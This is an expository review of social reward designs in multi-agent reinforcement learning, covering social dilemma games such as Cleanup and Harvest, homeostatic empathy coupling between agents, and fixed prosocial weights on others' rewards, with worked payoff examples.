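# Homeostatic empathy compared with other social rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

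## Social dilemmas and the games in which social rewards are tested

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to take actions that bring more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in a shared environment. Each usually learns only from its own reward, which causes problems when agents can gain at one another's expense. Such groups deplete shared resources and leave shared work undone, and every agent can end up with less reward than if they had all cooperated.

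One remedy is to make each agent's reward depend partly on the others. In homeostatic coupling, also known as homeostatic empathy, an agent has to keep a bodily state, such as its energy, in balance, and a partner's shortage counts partly as its own. Other designs add a fixed share of the other agents' rewards, penalise unequal earnings, reward an agent for influencing what others do, or adjust an agent's concern for another based on a guess about the other's goals. These social rewards can raise cooperation, and researchers test many of them in the same few games.

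### Agents, policies and rewards

The usual model is a Markov game. At each step the world is in some state, and each agent observes part of it, for example the squares of a grid around its own position. Each agent then picks an action. The actions together, with some chance mixed in, determine the next state and the reward that each agent receives. An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into a probability for each action. Agent $i$ trains its policy to maximise its expected discounted return,

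$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_i^t\right],$$

where $r_i^t$ is its reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, set it to 0.99. At that value a reward 200 steps away counts for about 13% of the same reward now.

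Their agents were independent learners, meaning that each trained on its own reward and treated the other agents as part of the environment. Such learners do not model how the others are learning, so the others' learning appears only as changes in the environment.

The extrinsic reward is the one the environment gives, such as +1 for eating an apple. A designer can add an intrinsic reward, which exists only inside the agent's training, and the agent then maximises the sum of the two. An intrinsic reward is social when it depends on the other agents' rewards, states or actions. Adding it doesn't change the game, so researchers still judge the group by its extrinsic rewards.

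### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt

The simplest social dilemmas have two agents, who each choose once, at the same moment, whether to cooperate or defect. Leibo and colleagues give these payoffs for two classic cases:

| The agent's choice | Its partner's choice | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 4 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
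| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent earns 1 more by defecting, whatever its partner does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. Two agents that maximize only their own payoffs both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Later sections reuse these four payoffs.

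The Stag Hunt swaps the top two payoffs. Two agents can bring down a stag together, but a lone hunter gets nothing, while foraging is safe. The outcomes where both hunt and where both forage are now stable, since neither agent gains by switching alone. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) explains the choice between them through each agent's beliefs about its partner. If an agent thinks its partner will hunt with probability $p$, hunting earns $4p$ on average and foraging earns $3p + (1-p)$, so hunting is better only if $p$ is above one half. If the lone hunter lost 2 points instead of getting 0, $p$ would have to exceed three quarters. As hunting alone gets worse, less doubt is needed to make an agent forage. Its partner then has more reason to doubt, and the pair drifts toward both foraging, which earns each of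 them less than hunting together.

Social rewards can produce cooperation more easily in a Stag Hunt than in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Stag Hunt, the reward only has to lead the agents to mutual cooperation, which is then stable without it. Agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma always have an incentive to defect, so the reward has to keep outweighing it.

### Dilemmas that unfold over time

In a matrix game, cooperating is a single move. Leibo and colleagues coined the term "sequential social dilemma" for games in which agents instead have to learn policies that amount to cooperating or defecting, over many steps and with a partial view of the world.

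A payoff table leaves out how hard each policy is to learn, and "Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" shows why this matters with two games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can shoot each other to remove a rival from play temporarily. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught. Matches between trained policies produced Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs in some settings of both games. Yet agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering, where hitting a rival is the difficult skill, and less in Wolfpack, where hunting together is the difficult skill.

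Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the definition to any number of agents. Let $R_c(\ell)$ be the average payoff of the cooperators when $\ell$ of the $N$ agents cooperate, and $R_d(\ell)$ the average payoff of the defectors. A game is a sequential social dilemma if it meets these conditions:

- Everyone cooperating pays better than everyone defecting: $R_c(N) > R_d(0)$.
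- A cooperator does better among cooperators than when defectors exploit it, which they write $R_c(N) > R_c(0)$.
- Defecting pays better than cooperating when few agents cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases.

Fear means that a lone cooperator loses out, and greed means that a lone defector profits. Both terms are labels for these payoff comparisons and imply nothing about feelings.

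A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, shows both fear and greed. The horizontal axis counts how many of the other agents cooperate. One line shows what the remaining agent earns by cooperating, and the other shows what it earns by defecting. The game has fear if the defection line is higher at the left end, and greed if it is higher at the right end. For the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the cooperation line runs from 0 to 3 and the defection line from 1 to 4, so defection is higher throughout and the game has both. In the Stag Hunt, the cooperation line runs from 0 to 4 and the defection line from 1 to 3, so the lines cross and the game has fear but not greed.

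In a larger game nobody can calculate these lines, so researchers measure them with sample policies. Hughes and colleagues forced the behaviour by altering the environment, for instance by stopping some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In *SocialJax*, a suite of fast versions of such games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) used agents trained on the whole group's reward as cooperators and agents trained on their own reward as defectors. Choosing different "cooperators" can change the diagram and which motive for defection appears in it.

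### Cleanup and Harvest

Two games recur throughout the research on social rewards. Both take place on a grid, where an agent earns +1 for each apple it eats. The rules below are the ones Hughes and colleagues used, with groups of five agents.

Cleanup is a public goods game, in which someone must make a sacrifice to provide what everyone shares. Apples grow in a field, and their growth depends on a separate river. At each step, new waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until the river is saturated at 40% coverage. Apple growth falls linearly as waste builds up and stops at saturation. Each episode starts with the river saturated, so no apples appear until an agent leaves the field and clears waste with a cleaning beam, which earns no reward.

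Harvest is a commons, a shared stock of apples that every agent is tempted to deplete. Agents cooperate by leaving apples unpicked. The game descends from the one in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). An apple grows back only if other apples are within two squares. The chance per step is 0.005 with one such neighbour, 0.02 with two and 0.05 with three or more. With no neighbours the chance is zero, so a patch that agents have picked clean stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps.

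Agents in both games also carry a fining beam. A hit takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, and a miss has no penalty. Agents can therefore punish each other, but at a large loss to the group, since one hit cancels the reward from 51 apples. The earlier game of Perolat and colleagues instead had a time-out beam, which removed the target from play for 25 steps without changing anyone's score. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2026) kept the same fine and, in some experiments, also made the cleaning beam fail half the time.

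Other details, such as maps and group sizes, also vary a good deal between versions of a game. In *SocialJax*, for example, a Harvest apple with a single neighbour regrows with probability 0.001 per step, a fifth of the older figure. Scores are therefore a poor guide to which social reward is better unless the same authors tested both in the same version.

### Why independent learners fail

In Cleanup the main obstacle is free riding. An agent that cleans gives up time collecting apples, and the apples that grow as a result go to whoever is in the field. Guo and colleagues found greed in their Schelling diagram for this game, meaning that once enough others clean, an agent earns more by staying among the apples. They also found that apples grew only when at least three agents cleaned, so an agent that tries cleaning alone gets no reward to learn from. Their independent learners ended with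 a return of 0, while agents trained on a common reward, the group's total, reached 970.

In Harvest, an agent is rewarded as soon as it eats an apple, but the damage appears much later, as apples that fail to grow. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple that regrows after 200 steps is worth about 0.13 of an apple now, and only if the agent that held back gets to eat it. In a group, another agent often eats it instead. In *SocialJax*, independent learners in the open-field version of Harvest scored 67, compared with 420 under a common reward. The Schelling diagram for that version showed fear, since a single defector could do severe damage by taking the last apple of a patch, which then never recovered.

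The delay alone does not prevent an agent from learning to harvest sustainably. Perolat and colleagues first trained a single agent on a small map, and it learned to do so. A group did well at first because its members moved at random and were bad at finding apples. After about 900 episodes they had become efficient, and the stock of apples collapsed in every episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random. Returns later recovered, mostly because the agents learned to remove each other from play with a beam, which left fewer agents harvesting at any one time. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents' policies were much less sustainable.

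Both games involve free riding and delayed rewards, since a cleaner also waits for its apples and a harvester that holds back also leaves apples for free riders. Hughes and colleagues call the first a collective action problem and the second a credit assignment problem, the task of working out which earlier action caused a later reward. A social reward may help with either, by changing which actions are most rewarding or by giving agents a signal before they get the apples.

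### Measuring how well a group does

The most common measure is collective return, the total extrinsic reward of all agents in an episode. Some papers divide it by the length of the episode, which changes only the scale. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards, so a low figure means they depleted the resource early. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) reports an average of step 46 out of 1,000 for independent learners in Harvest.

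Neither measure shows who got the apples. Equality does so through the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. If $R_i$ is the return of agent $i$,

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_i R_i},$$

which equals 1 when all agents earn the same. Mohamed and colleagues add the lowest agent return, which is simply what the poorest agent earns, and Nash welfare, a geometric mean of the returns. An ordinary average adds the returns and divides by $N$; a geometric mean multiplies them and takes the $N$th root, so one very small return drags down the whole figure. In their version,

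$$NW = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log\left(1 + \max(R_i, 0)\right)\right) - 1.$$

The added 1 keeps a single zero from making the whole result zero. Each agent's return is first averaged over many episodes, so a group whose members take turns at the river counts as equal.

Take two invented groups of five playing Cleanup:

| | Returns | Collective return | Equality | Lowest return | Nash welfare |
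|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400, 400, 400, 300, 0 | 1,500 | 0.76 | 0 | 113 |
| Group B | 240 each | 1,200 | 1 | 240 | 240 |

Group A has the best collective return, even though one of its five members gets nothing. Its equality score also looks respectable, because the other four members have similar returns. The problem is visible only in the last two columns.

A high total can hide an agent that gets nothing. One set of socially motivated agents trained by Mohamed and colleagues averaged 1,530 apples per episode in Cleanup, but the poorest agent earned 0 and Nash welfare was 70. In Harvest, a single agent took about 560 of the 657 apples. Fairness scores can also mislead, by favouring a group that collects little. Seven independent learners in Harvest collected only 211 apples but shared them so evenly that their Nash welfare was 30, compared with 6 for the group that collected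 657. Fines can push returns below zero, where the equality formula is no longer meaningful and this version of Nash welfare treats every loss as a zero. A comparison of social rewards therefore needs at least one measure of the total and one of the poorest agent.

### When the others do not cooperate

These dilemmas remain hard for more capable agents. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had eight large language models play extended versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules, in teams of five and over five trials. In nearly every team the cleaning fell to fewer agents as the trials went on, and every team exhausted the orchard.

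Mixed teams of five different models also played the games. In Cleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning after noticing that others had stopped. Its cleaning was enough to keep the river usable, but the models that cleaned least gained most, and Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies. It may still have earned more than it would have by stopping, since the apples might then have run out for everyone. In Harvest, where one model's restraint could not save the orchard from the other four, Claude stopped holding back, noting that "Apples held back mostly go to others". The orchard was depleted as fast as in the weaker teams.

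How well an agent does with a social reward therefore depends heavily on the other agents in the game. Three questions apply to every design: what the agent must observe about another agent (its rewards, its bodily state, or only its visible behaviour), how that information enters the agent's own reward, and what the agent does when the other accepts help and gives nothing back.

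## Homeostatic coupling: a partner's need added to one's own

Homeostatic coupling builds on homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which each agent has a simulated body and its reward comes from changes in that body. In Cleanup and Harvest, by contrast, the reward is points for eating apples.

### Reward as a fall in drive

Animals keep internal quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, used this process to define reward. Each internal quantity $h_i$ has a set point $h_i^*$, the value that the agent tries to keep. A single number, the drive, measures how far the internal state lies from its set points:

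$$D = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

The constants $n$ and $m$ set the shape of the function. If both are 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance. For an agent with one internal quantity, $n = 2$ and $m = 1$ make the drive the square of the deviation. The reward at each step is proportional to the fall in drive:

$$r = k\,(D_{\text{now}} - D_{\text{next}})$$

Here $k$ is a positive constant that sets the scale.

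Suppose an agent's energy has a set point of 0, its drive is the square of its energy, a meal adds 0.1 to its energy, and $k$ is 100. If its energy is −0.5, a meal reduces the drive from 0.25 to 0.16, for a reward of 9. At −0.1, the same meal gives a reward of 1. At the set point, it raises the agent's energy to +0.1 and gives a reward of −1. Food is therefore more rewarding when the agent is hungrier and becomes a punishment once the agent is full. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) lists both properties among the main features of the approach.

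An agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body stable. Adding up the discounted rewards over a long run gives

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t k\,(D_t - D_{t+1}) = k\left[D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1}\gamma^{t-1} D_t\right].$$

The agent cannot change its starting drive $D_0$, so it can increase the return only by keeping later drives small. Keramati and Gutkin proved that maximizing the return is equivalent to minimizing the drives if the agent discounts the future. Without discounting, every drive between the first and the last cancels out, so an agent that nearly starves and then recovers gets the same return as one that stays healthy throughout.

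They compare this to a one-hour walk from a drop-off point on a hill to a pick-up point, where height stands for drive. If each metre down adds one to the score and each metre up subtracts one, every route has the same total score. If earlier metres count for more, the best route goes straight to the valley and stays there as long as possible.

### Adding a partner's drive

To couple two agents, the designer adds the partner's drive to the agent's own:

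$$D = D_{\text{self}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

The coupling weight $w$ sets how much the partner's need counts. At 0 the agent regulates only its own body, and at 1 both bodies count equally. The reward is still $k$ times the fall in $D$, so the agent also earns reward when its partner's need falls. The formula resembles adding the partner's reward with a fixed weight, except that it requires the partner to have a bodily state.

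In the example above, suppose the agent's energy is −0.1, its partner's is −0.5 and the coupling weight is 0.5. If the agent holds one meal, eating it earns a reward of 1 and giving it away earns half of 9, or 4.5. If both agents are at −0.5, eating earns 9 and giving earns 4.5, so the agent keeps the meal. At this weight, giving starts to earn more than eating when the partner's shortage is about twice the agent's own.

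Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, trained agents with this reward in three small worlds. A longer paper, Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, added agents that have to infer a partner's state. Both compared four conditions:

| Condition | Does the agent observe its partner's energy? | Does the partner's drive enter the reward? |
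|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes, with $w = 0.5$ |
| Full | Yes | Yes, with $w = 0.5$ |

The labels "cognitive" and "affective" come from a distinction between knowing what another feels and sharing the feeling. In these experiments, they describe only which numbers enter the agent's inputs and its reward. An affective agent earns reward when its partner recovers, but it has no input that shows when the partner is hungry.

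### The food-sharing game

The first world imitates an experiment by the primatologist Frans de Waal, in which a capuchin monkey with food could share it through a mesh with a monkey that had none. One agent, the Possessor, chooses between EAT and PASS at every step. The other, the Partner, has no actions. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. A High agent drops to Low with probability 0.1 per step, and a Low agent stays Low until it gets food. EAT makes the Possessor High and PASS makes the Partner High. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

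When energy had only two levels, Yoshida and Man used a different form of drive, which Keramati and Gutkin had also discussed. They assigned a desirability of 0.95 to High and 0.05 to Low, and defined the drive as the negative logarithm of desirability. The drive is then $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$ when energy is High and $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.00$ when it is Low.

Consider a Possessor with High energy. If it eats, it is certain to be High at the next step, with a drive of 0.05. If it passes, it has a one in ten chance of becoming Low, so its expected drive is $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 3.00 \approx 0.35$. The same calculation for every combination of states gives the expected drives after each action:

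| Possessor | Partner | Own drive after EAT | Own drive after PASS | Coupled drive after EAT | Coupled drive after PASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| High | Low | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.55 | 0.37 |
| Low | High | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.22 | 3.02 |
| Low | Low | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.55 | 3.02 |

An uncoupled Possessor minimises its own drive, which is lower after EAT in every row. Looking further ahead doesn't help the Partner, because a Possessor that always eats keeps its drive at 0.05, the lowest possible. Observing the Partner's energy changes none of these numbers.

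With coupling, PASS is better only in the row where the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low. Passing then raises the Possessor's own expected drive by about 0.29 but lowers the Partner's weighted drive by about 1.47. The Possessor does better to eat in the other rows, where both agents are Low or the Partner is already High. This policy is also the best over the long run with the experiments' discount factor of 0.99.

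The trained agents largely behaved this way. Yoshida and Man ran each condition 20 times and measured how long both agents survived, up to a limit of 2,000 steps. Episodes became long in the affective and full conditions but stayed short throughout training in the none and cognitive conditions, where the Possessor rarely passed.

With full coupling, the Possessor passed food mostly when the Partner's energy was Low, as expected from the table. With affective coupling, the Possessor could not observe the Partner's energy, so it passed often and gave the Partner more food than necessary. Observing the Partner's energy therefore made help more selective, but only coupling led the Possessor to help.

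### Carrying food to a partner

Helping takes one action in the food-sharing game but a sequence of actions in the second world, a grid. The grid is a row of five squares with food at the right end and an immobile Partner at the left. The Possessor has to pick up food and then either eat it or carry it across the row and give it to the Partner. Energy is now a continuous number with a set point of 0. It falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 with a meal, and the drive is the square of the energy level. The episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1.

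Helping takes time, but the Possessor has enough to feed both itself and its partner. A meal covers an agent's needs for about 33 steps. In that time the Possessor needs two steps to pick up and eat its own meal, and ten to deliver one to its partner: one to pick up the food, four to walk left, one to pass it and four to walk back.

The third world is a two-dimensional field in which both agents can move, eat and pass food. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can no longer move. While both agents can move, each also has a 0.0005 chance per step of an accident that drops its energy to −0.7 and immobilizes it. Energy falls by 0.001 per step and the episode ends when it reaches −1, so the other agent has about 300 steps to bring food.

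Coupling again determined whether agents learned to help. In both worlds, the none and cognitive agents did not, and episodes stayed short. In the field, Yoshida and Man show an affective agent fetching food for an immobile partner, which could then move again. In the grid, the Partner's drive varied more in the affective condition than in the full one, probably because an affective Possessor delivered food without information about the Partner's hunger. The field result doesn't seem to depend on meal size, which was 0.3 in the 2024 version and 0.1 in the 2025 version.

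### Inferring need from a partner's expression

In the experiments so far, the simulation supplied the partner's exact energy, either to the agent's inputs or to its reward. Animals have to infer a partner's state from outward signs such as facial expressions. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an expression, a list of five numbers that others can observe. A small neural network with random, fixed weights produces the expression from the agent's internal state. The two agents have identical networks.

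The Possessor observes its own energy and its own expression, so it can learn how the two are related. During training, a second network, which they call a self-decoder, learns to recover the Possessor's energy from the Possessor's expression. It minimises the average squared error

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\text{dec}(v_n) - s_n\right)^2,$$

where $s_n$ is the Possessor's energy in example $n$, $v_n$ is its expression and $\text{dec}$ is the decoder. The Possessor then applies the same decoder to the Partner's expression. The result is an estimate of the Partner's energy, from which the Possessor computes the Partner's drive and adds it to its own with a weight of 0.5. It never needs to be told the Partner's true energy.

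Yoshida and Man tested this in the food-sharing game and the grid. They also varied what the Possessor observed in the cognitive and full conditions, which was either the Partner's raw expression or the energy decoded from it. For comparison, they repeated each test with a decoder that kept its random starting weights. In the grid, both agents survived for the following number of steps on average, over 20 runs with 95% confidence intervals:

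| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full, raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full, decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

The cognitive agents gave the Partner little or no useful help. A Partner that starts at its set point and never eats reaches −1 after about 333 steps, close to the 356 steps in the table. With a trained decoder, coupling extended survival at least sixfold. The full condition had the highest averages, but its intervals overlap with those of the affective condition, so the benefit of also observing the Partner is less certain here than the benefit of coupling.

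The right-hand column shows that coupled agents with an untrained decoder, whose estimates are essentially arbitrary, still survived three to five times as long on average as cognitive agents. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and found no such effect in the food-sharing game. They suggest that the continuous energy values in the grid may be responsible, but leave the question open. Perhaps a random decoder's output still changes with the Partner's energy. In some runs, feeding the Partner would then happen to lower its estimated drive, and the Possessor would learn to feed it even though the estimate was inaccurate. This would fit the wide intervals, which suggest that some runs went well and others badly.

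Training the decoder clearly helped in the full condition. The evidence that accurate decoding matters is weaker in the affective condition, where the intervals overlap.

The method also assumes that both agents express need in the same way. Yoshida and Man justify this by comparing the agents to animals of one species, whose expressions come from similar bodies. If a partner expressed need differently, a decoder trained on the agent's own expressions could mistake hunger for fullness. A partner could also gain food by displaying a need it doesn't have.

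### A planner that scores only its own state

A trained network doesn't show how it reaches a decision. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, avoided this problem by building a coupled agent by hand, without learning. The agent simulates the results of possible actions and picks those with the best score. The score depends only on the agent's own predicted internal state, with no term for the partner's welfare.

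The controller extends an earlier single-agent design from Sanyal (2026), in *ReCoN-Ipsundrum*. It computes four internal signals:

- valence, which measures how close the agent is to its set point
- arousal, which rises with demands on the body and with errors in predicting its state
- salience, a trace of sensory stimulation that persists after the stimulus ends
- body-budget error, which in the social version is simply the coupled need

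The planner multiplies these by 2.0, −1.2, −0.8 and −0.4 and sums the results over the simulated steps. In the single-agent version, adding valence and arousal cut average hazard contacts in a grid world from 2.45 to 0.26, so these signals can guide behaviour without a partner.

For the social version, Sanyal gave each agent an energy level between 0 and 1. An agent's need is how far its energy falls below the set point, and a surplus doesn't count. The coupled need is the agent's own need plus $w$ times its partner's. It affects the score through the internal signals, so a hungry partner worsens the agent's own predicted state.

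In the simplest test, the agent has one food item and chooses once whether to eat it, pass it to a passive partner or do nothing. The agent's energy starts at 0.55 and the partner's at 0.20. Sanyal calculated that the best choice switches from eating to passing at a coupling weight of about 0.91. Without coupling, the agent ate the food and finished at 0.79, while the partner finished at 0.19. At a weight of 0.95, the agent passed the food and finished at 0.54, while the partner finished at 0.44.

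Sanyal also broke down the score for passing minus the score for eating, so that a positive total means the agent passes:

| Coupling weight | Valence | Arousal | Salience | Body-budget error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.500 | +0.150 | 0 | −0.050 | −0.400 |
| 0.95 | −0.100 | +0.208 | 0 | −0.031 | +0.077 |

Coupling greatly reduced the valence advantage of eating but did not reverse it. The agent passed only because the score also included arousal, which favoured passing even without coupling. Without the arousal column, the second row would add up to −0.131 and the agent would eat. The threshold of 0.91 therefore depends on the weights that Sanyal chose for the score, and we can infer little from it about how strongly other agents need to be coupled.

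### Rescue in a corridor and its limits

Sanyal's second test requires planning. The agent starts in the middle of a corridor, with food at the left end, a passive partner at the right end and a hazard in the centre. It looks ten steps ahead in an 18-step episode. The uncoupled agent fetched the food, ate it and stayed idle. The coupled agent carried the food across the corridor and gave it to the partner at step 9. The coupled agent's final energy was 0.605, compared with 0.745 for the uncoupled agent, while its partner's was 0.27, compared with 0.02 for the uncoupled agent's partner.

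Letting an uncoupled agent observe its partner's energy had no effect in either test. It had no effect on coupled agents either, because the coupling already used that information. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing game, observation made help more selective because the affective agents otherwise lacked that information when choosing an action.

Since the parts of the planner are separate, Sanyal could also disable the coupling while leaving everything else in place. The study used three interventions, called lesions by analogy with brain research. The agent still helped in both tests after a sham lesion, which left the coupling intact. It stopped helping when Sanyal switched the coupling off or fed it an incorrect value for the partner's energy. Helping therefore required accurate information about the partner, not just an extra number in the agent's calculations. The tests contain no randomness,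 and 64 repetitions of each condition gave identical results.

Coupling still did not guarantee a rescue. Sanyal varied the weight on the partner's need from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, at three levels of metabolic load. The load affects how much energy an agent uses to live and move, and how much it gains from food. At low load the agent helped at every weight from 0.25 upward, although its own energy loss rose sharply at a weight of 1. At medium and high load it never helped, even when its partner's need counted as much as its own. Because the load changed several quantities at once, it is unclear which of them prevented the rescue.

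Helping began at a much lower weight in the corridor than in the single decision. Sanyal attributes this to the different layout, planning horizon and energy use. The horizon alone can have a large effect. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing game, a High Possessor that considered only the next step would pass food to a Low Partner at any weight above 0.1. If it also counted later steps, with a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold would fall to about 0.011, because one meal keeps the Partner High for ten steps on average. Whether a given coupling weight leads to helping therefore depends on the game and the planning horizon.

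### Why observation alone had no effect

In both sets of experiments, observing a partner's need led to help only when that need also affected the agent's own regulation. In Sanyal's planner this follows from the design. At a coupling weight of 0, nothing about the partner can affect the score, so Sanyal limits the claim to this controller. Yoshida and Man's cognitive agents could have learned to act on the partner's energy, since their networks received it as input. But in the food-sharing game and the grid they had nothing to gain by helping, because the Partner could never do anything for them.

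An uncoupled agent might have a reason to help if it depended on its partner. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, cite the coupling experiments but argue that care can also grow out of self-preservation. On their account, an agent that must survive for a long time in an uncertain world benefits from keeping its options open. If other agents help it do so, protecting those agents is in its own interest. The paper presents a theoretical framework and doesn't test this prediction.

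The 2-D field comes closest to such a test, since an injured agent cannot survive without its partner. Uncoupled agents didn't learn to help there, but the set-up gave them little reason to. An agent has an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, while a reward just 100 steps away is discounted to about 37% of its immediate value. The rule for ending episodes weakens the incentive further. Homeostatic reward depends only on changes in drive, so ending an episode gives the same return as continuing it forever with the drive fixed at its last value. A well-fed agent therefore loses almost nothing when its partner dies and the episode stops. Sanyal let the corridor episodes continue after a partner's death, so the ending could not influence the agent's choice.

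A stronger test would need partners that can return help or withhold it. In four of the five worlds, the partner had no actions. In the 2-D field, both agents used the same network and learned from pooled experience, so a helpful agent never met a selfish one. Every experiment had exactly two agents. Neither author tested coupling in a larger group, such as the five agents in Cleanup or Harvest, where the designer would have to decide whether to sum or average the others' drives. With a sum and a weight of 0.5, four partners as hungry as the agent would together count twice as much as its own hunger.

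## Fixed weights on other agents' rewards

Homeostatic coupling requires a partner with a bodily state. A simpler motive works in any game that gives rewards: the agent multiplies another agent's reward by a fixed number, the prosocial weight, and adds the result to its own. For two agents,

$$u_i = r_i + b\,r_j,$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the extrinsic rewards, $b$ is the prosocial weight and $u_i$, the agent's utility, is what it learns to maximise. At a weight of 0 the agent is selfish, and at 1 it values both rewards equally.

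### The weight at which cooperation becomes the better move

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, whatever the partner does. It therefore changes the agent's utility by $-1 + 3b$, which is positive once the weight passes 1/3. At a weight of 1/2, the utilities are:

| The agent's choice | Its partner's choice | Own payoff | Partner's payoff | Utility |
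|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Cooperating now gives the agent higher utility whether its partner cooperates or defects. But if the partner defects, the cooperating agent still gets 0 points, and its utility of 2 comes entirely from the partner's gain.

Other payoffs can give two thresholds instead of one. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, derive one threshold for an agent facing a cooperator and another for an agent facing a defector. Suppose the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 5 instead of 4. Cooperating with a cooperator would then lower the agent's own payoff by 2 and raise its partner's by 3, so the weight would have to exceed 2/3. Cooperating with a defector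 would lower the agent's payoff by 1 and raise its partner's by 4, so the weight would only have to exceed 1/4. An agent with a weight of 1/2 would therefore cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators.

Researchers write the weighted sum in several ways. Multiplying a whole utility by a positive number does not change which action is best, so only the ratio between the two coefficients matters. For two agents the forms convert as follows:

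| Form | Utility | Threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial weight | own + $b$ × other's | $b = 1/3$ |
| Share given to the other | $(1-\alpha)$ × own + $\alpha$ × other's | $\alpha = 1/4$ |
| Angle | $\cos\theta$ × own + $\sin\theta$ × other's | $\theta \approx 18.4°$ |
| Share kept | $s$ × own + $(1-s)$ × other's | $s = 3/4$ |

### Why a prosocial agent can gain in a Stag Hunt

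A weight on a partner's reward looks like a sacrifice, but Peysakhovich and Lerer showed in 2017 that it can raise an agent's own long-run payoff. Their result applies to Stag Hunts. Let $h$ be the payoff from hunting together, $g$ from hunting alone, $c$ from foraging while the partner hunts and $m$ from foraging together. An agent that gives a share $\alpha$ to its partner's reward hunts if it expects its partner to do so with a probability above

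$$p^* = \frac{(m-g) - \alpha(c-g)}{h+m-g-c}.$$

With the first section's payoffs ($h=4$, $c=3$, $m=1$, $g=0$), the threshold is $(1-3\alpha)/2$, which is 1/2 for a selfish agent ($\alpha=0$), as before. At a share of 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.2. Above a share of 1/3, the agent hunts no matter what it expects its partner to do, because even if it hunts alone, its partner gets 3 points instead of 1.

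Even a selfish partner starts hunting as it sees the agent hunt more often, because it learns that hunting earns 4 and foraging only 3. Both then earn 4 instead of the 1 they would get by foraging together. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either agent's share enlarges the set of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting. Above a certain share, one prosocial agent is enough to make joint hunting the only stable outcome. They extended the proof to symmetric games with more than two strategies, provided that every pair of strategies forms a Stag Hunt.

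They then trained pairs of agents in a Stag Hunt where joint hunting paid 2 and foraging always paid 1. The prosocial agents valued their own and their partner's rewards equally ($\alpha = 0.5$). Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, but neither guaranteed that the pair would hunt together. The formula suggests this is because, for these payoffs, a share of 0.5 only halves how likely a partner must be to hunt before an agent will hunt too. Agents that doubt each other enough at the start can therefore still end up foraging.

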